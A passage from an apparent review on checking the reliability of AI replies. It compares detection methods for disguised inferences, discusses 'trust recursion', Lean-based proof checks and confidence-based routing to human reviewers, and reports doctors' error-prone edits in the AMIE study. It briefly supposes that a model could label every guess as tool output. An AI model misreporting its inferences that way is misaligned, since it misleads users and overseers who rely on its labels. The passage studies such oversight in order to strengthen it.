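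Basu tested the system on 1,800 invented replies, two-thirds of which contained a planted error. One kind of error was an inference worded as though it came directly from the tool. The table shows how often four methods caught this kind of error, and how often they flagged replies with no planted error.

| Method | What it observes | Disguised inferences caught | Clean replies flagged | Added time |
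|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | Hedges, citations and numbers | 15% | 8% | 2 ms |
| Asking again | Whether a second answer agrees | 55% | 12% | 3–5 s |
| Trained classifier | Statistical features of the reply | 72% | 10% | 50 ms |
| Declared types and receipts | The model's labels and the tool records | 82% | 4% | 12 ms |

This is the closest we have to a direct comparison between wording and its alternatives, and wording did far worse at finding disguised inferences. The size of the gap is less certain. Basu planted the errors, so the test may not show how honestly a model would label its own mistakes. The system's overall detection rate is also reported as 91%, but it should match the 87% average across the six kinds of error, since each kind is equally common.

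Models included the labels in 85% to 92% of replies, and the system treated the rest as having no evidence. A model could also label every guess as tool output, which is a more basic problem. *Grading the Graders* (2026) calls a related problem "trust recursion", in which a checker has to verify a condition that the model under test itself declared. Receipts limit the damage from invented tool calls and wrong numbers, but they help much less with claims like "Alice seems worried". The checker also doesn't test whether an inference follows from its premises.

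*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) relies less on trust. Its system translates a claim about a table, such as how many more goals one football team scored than another, into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The model fetches the values and proposes a proof. The system releases the answer if the proof passes the check and otherwise gives no answer. This is very strict, but it works only for claims that someone can state formally, which excludes most advice and opinion.

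### Sending doubtful cases to people

Human review is expensive, so only some outputs can be sent to a reviewer. The model's own confidence is informative on average in selecting them. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), models gave claims in biographies a mean confidence of 0.92 when the evidence supported them and 0.83 when it contradicted them. But only five claims were contradicted, and one of them had a confidence of at least 0.90. A rule that sent only claims below 0.90 to a reviewer would have released it.

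The reviewers make mistakes as well. In the AMIE study, experienced doctors read each summary and edited the draft message before deciding whether to send it. This took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, though the doctors found the editing mentally demanding. Their edits improved the diagnosis in 7% of cases and made it worse in 22%. Independent doctors judged that 43% of the messages had not received the right edits. Reviewers might do better with special training and a way to contact the patient themselves, which these doctors didn't have.

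When Google's researchers moved to real patients in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a doctor watched every conversation live and could step in. That is a sensible precaution for a first trial, but it takes up the doctor's time even during the many turns that contain no advice.
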